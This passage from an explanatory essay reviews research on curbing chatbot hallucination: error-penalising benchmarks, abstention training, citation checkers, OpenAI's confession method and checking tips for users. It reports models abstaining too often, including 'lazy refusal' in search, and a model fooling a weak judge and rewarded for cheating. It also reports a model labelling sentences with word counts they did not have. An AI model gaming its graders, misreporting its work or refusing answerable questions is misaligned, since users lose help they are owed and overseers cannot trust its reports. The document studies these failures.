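Prominent rankings have begun to penalise errors. Anthropic used the net score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite. AA-Omniscience now makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's main Intelligence Index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted in their preprint, where they argued that separate hallucination tests would not be enough and that established benchmarks should penalise errors. But the same index gives 10% of its weight to HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions on which abstaining still earns nothing.

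The index's formula is also flawed because it can lower a model's score for giving more correct answers. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so each extra correct answer shrinks the denominator. Claude Fable 5.2's rounded results are 79% right and 12% wrong. If a model with those results correctly answered another 100 of the 3,000 questions and made no new errors, its accuracy would rise to 82%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 57% to 68%. On the published weights, its combined score would fall from about 10.0 to 9.8 out of 15. A score that deducts a fixed penalty for each error can't fall when a model gives more correct answers and makes no new errors.

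*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 (equivalent to a threshold of 80%) to commercial products that answer from a customer's documents. Some of the test questions have no answer in the documents. The researchers don't tell the products about the penalty, so as to measure the caution the makers have built in. This is closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the penalty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) suggests reporting scores across a range of penalties, so that readers can see how heavily errors must be penalised before a model is no longer worth consulting.

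None of this work shows that a change in grading has reduced fabrication in a released chatbot. A new scoring rule can affect chatbots only if developers use it to select or train models.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can use the same rule as a reward in reinforcement learning. The simplest version gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. *KARL* (2026) describes how this reward can make a model abstain too often. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, so it learns that abstaining is safer. Once it abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, and training no longer favours one over another. The model therefore never learns to answer questions that it could have learned to answer.

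A fixed penalty also builds in a single level of caution. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow whatever accuracy target the user states. An earlier attempt had produced a model that ignored the target, and they traced the failure to how the usual training method adjusts rewards. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

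Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjusted values are also 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted values are again 1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one. He and colleagues left out this division, and shrank the rewards for high targets as training went on so that the largest penalties would not outweigh everything else.

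This worked at least in part. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. If those averages pool all the questions, wrong answers fell from about 26% of the total to 10% and correct ones from 55% to 41%, so the model lost nearly one correct answer for each error it avoided.

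Many of the tests involved mathematics or science, but the results were much worse on tests of factual recall, which matter most here. On two of these, AA-Omniscience and a checked version of SimpleQA, the trained models scored below zero on average, so they would have done better by refusing every question, though they still beat models trained only for correctness. He and colleagues say that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room for choosing between questions the model can and can't solve. But fabrication usually happens when knowledge is missing, and a model that recognised the gap could have abstained.

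Trained caution can also fail when the threshold or the prompt changes. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow two stated confidence thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9, and then tested it on others. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered about 1%, and it withheld about 95% of the correct answers that an estimate of its confidence rated as safe to give. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered more than 93% of the questions. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the added instruction still stopped it from abstaining reliably.

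When a chatbot can search, rewarding it for abstaining can teach it to give up early, because declining is easier than carrying out a long search. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "lazy refusal" and counters it by giving a smaller reward for abstaining on questions that the model could probably answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) tries to make refusals more useful by rewarding a small model for saying what information is missing. According to the paper, the model got better at this while still doing well on answerable questions.

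A model can give a doubtful answer with a confidence level instead of withholding it. This preserves correct guesses, and people judge answers better when the wording matches the model's confidence. But it relies on readers to take that confidence into account. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

Software can also apply the threshold for the model. Moon asked models whether their answers were correct, used questions with known answers to convert the replies into probabilities, and withheld every answer below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this let through 46% of answers, of which 71% were right. The conversion did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than withholding every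 answer. A company would probably have to repeat the fitting for each kind of question.

### Checking what the source says

Web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in the HalluHard conversations, but in many of the remaining errors the model cited a real source for a claim not found in it. Search can put the right document, or at least its title and summary, in the model's context, but the model can still write sentences that don't match the document.

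A citation checker compares each claim with its source, as the HalluHard judge does. If the source doesn't support the claim, the checker can delete the claim, flag it or ask the model to try again. Checking only that the source exists is much easier and would have caught *Varghese*, but not Bing's story about Boris Johnson's indictment, which linked to a genuine newspaper article.

About 88% of the HalluHard judge's verdicts about content matched those of human checkers. Suppose a checker were right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims, and 30% of a chatbot's claims were unsupported. Of every 100 claims, the checker would correctly pass 61.6 and wrongly pass 3.6, so about 5.5% of the claims that passed would be unsupported, down from 30% before checking. It would also reject 8.4 supported claims. That looks like a good trade-off for a legal brief, though nobody has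 measured it in a released product, and opening every source takes time and money.

This kind of checker can't verify that the source is true. If a web page contains a false rumour and the chatbot reports it accurately, the claim passes. Citation checking therefore helps against fabrication but does little about misinformation.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to get models to report their own failings. The model first answers as usual. The software then instructs it to write a confession about that answer. In the confession, the model lists the stated and implied instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

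OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce confessions. During training, a separate reward model scored each confession for honesty alone, and that score had no effect on the reward for the main answer. If the model cheated and then admitted it, it kept any reward from cheating and received a further reward for the admission. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line on which culprits can report themselves.

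In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that often had a different number of words. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not followed.

OpenAI's headline result is that the model broke an instruction without confessing in only 4.4% of cases, averaged over tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. This is a share of all cases, so it depends partly on how often the model misbehaved. The results for hallucination are more useful. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives averages for five tests:

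| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The figures add up to 95.3%, and the article doesn't account for the rest.) The model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations, but about 22% of its confessions were false alarms. A product that withdrew every answer with a confession would therefore lose many sound ones.

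The theory is that admitting a fault is easier than inventing a cover story that satisfies the judge. In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge, which the model learned to fool in its main answers. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that this advantage disappears when the confession reports no problem. A judge can look for a particular fault that the model admits, but checking a claim that nothing is wrong is as hard as checking the answer itself. The objection applies strongly to invented facts, because a judge that can't tell whether a paper exists also can't tell whether the model is being honest when it vouches for that paper in a confession.

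A model also can't confess to an error that it doesn't recognise. Training rewards an honest account of what the model believes it did, and the judge doesn't have the correct answers. If the model treats an invented title as real, it will sincerely report that the reference is correct. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion or from ambiguous instructions. Confessions should therefore work well for cases like o1-preview's brownie links, where the model wrote in its reasoning that it could not look anything up. They are less promising for cases like the paper that Claude wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy, where the model's internal signal for a known answer was active.

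Confessions report failures but don't prevent them, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, so the false answer still reaches the user unless the product acts on the report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess also changes the weights that produce its ordinary answers, which could in theory make those answers worse. Its own method puts the honest reporting in a separate add-on, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer.

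### What users can do

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is a poor way to test a doubtful answer because the question adds no new facts. The model may keep or drop its answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

It is better to check a claim in a new conversation, and some evidence supports this. In the snowballing experiment, GPT-4 rejected most of its false supporting claims when researchers asked about them separately, though GPT-4 is now an old model and the test included no true claims. The question should be neutral, such as "Is 9677 divisible by 13?", because a model may agree with whatever the user seems to assume.

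Asking the original question twice, which Kalai and colleagues automated on SimpleQA, has stronger support. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the accuracy and net scores they report. All figures are percentages of the questions.

| | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, two must agree | Wrong, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
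| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For GPT-5, the method removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. A user can do much the same by asking the same question in two separate conversations and comparing the answers. Agreement doesn't prove an answer is right, since 14 of the 56 answers GPT-5 kept were wrong, and some fabrications are the same every time.

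Telling a model that it may abstain can also reduce errors. In Moon's experiment, small models given a line offering "I abstain" answered only 9% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, and got 84% of those right. When they had to answer every question, they got 35% to 61% right, so the line suppressed most of their correct answers along with the errors. Larger commercial models may react less drastically.

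Other common advice is plausible but has less evidence behind it. Walsh's article on the Boston Consulting Group study recommends checking facts outside the chat, requesting neutral, academic answers, and having separate "judge agents" criticise the output. The study recorded how GPT-4 replied to consultants who questioned it and did not test any of these measures. Asking for the evidence for and against a claim also has less evidence behind it. It should help because it avoids inviting the chatbot to argue for one side, but a model can invent evidence for both sides, so the reply is best used as a list of things to look up.

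A second model is a reasonable critic if it can open the sources, as the HalluHard judge did. If it relies on memory alone, it may lack the same facts the first model lacks. Kalai and colleagues note that models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. Still, disagreement between two models is a useful warning. Comparing answers would have immediately exposed the three different titles given for Kalai's dissertation.

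Checking a claim outside the conversation tests it directly, so the practice needs no experiment to justify it. For a reference, this means searching a catalogue or database for the exact title, opening the document and finding the passage. For code, it means running the program and confirming that any package it installs is the intended one. A failed search, like Steven Schwartz's for *Varghese*, is also evidence against a reference, especially if the database should contain the item.
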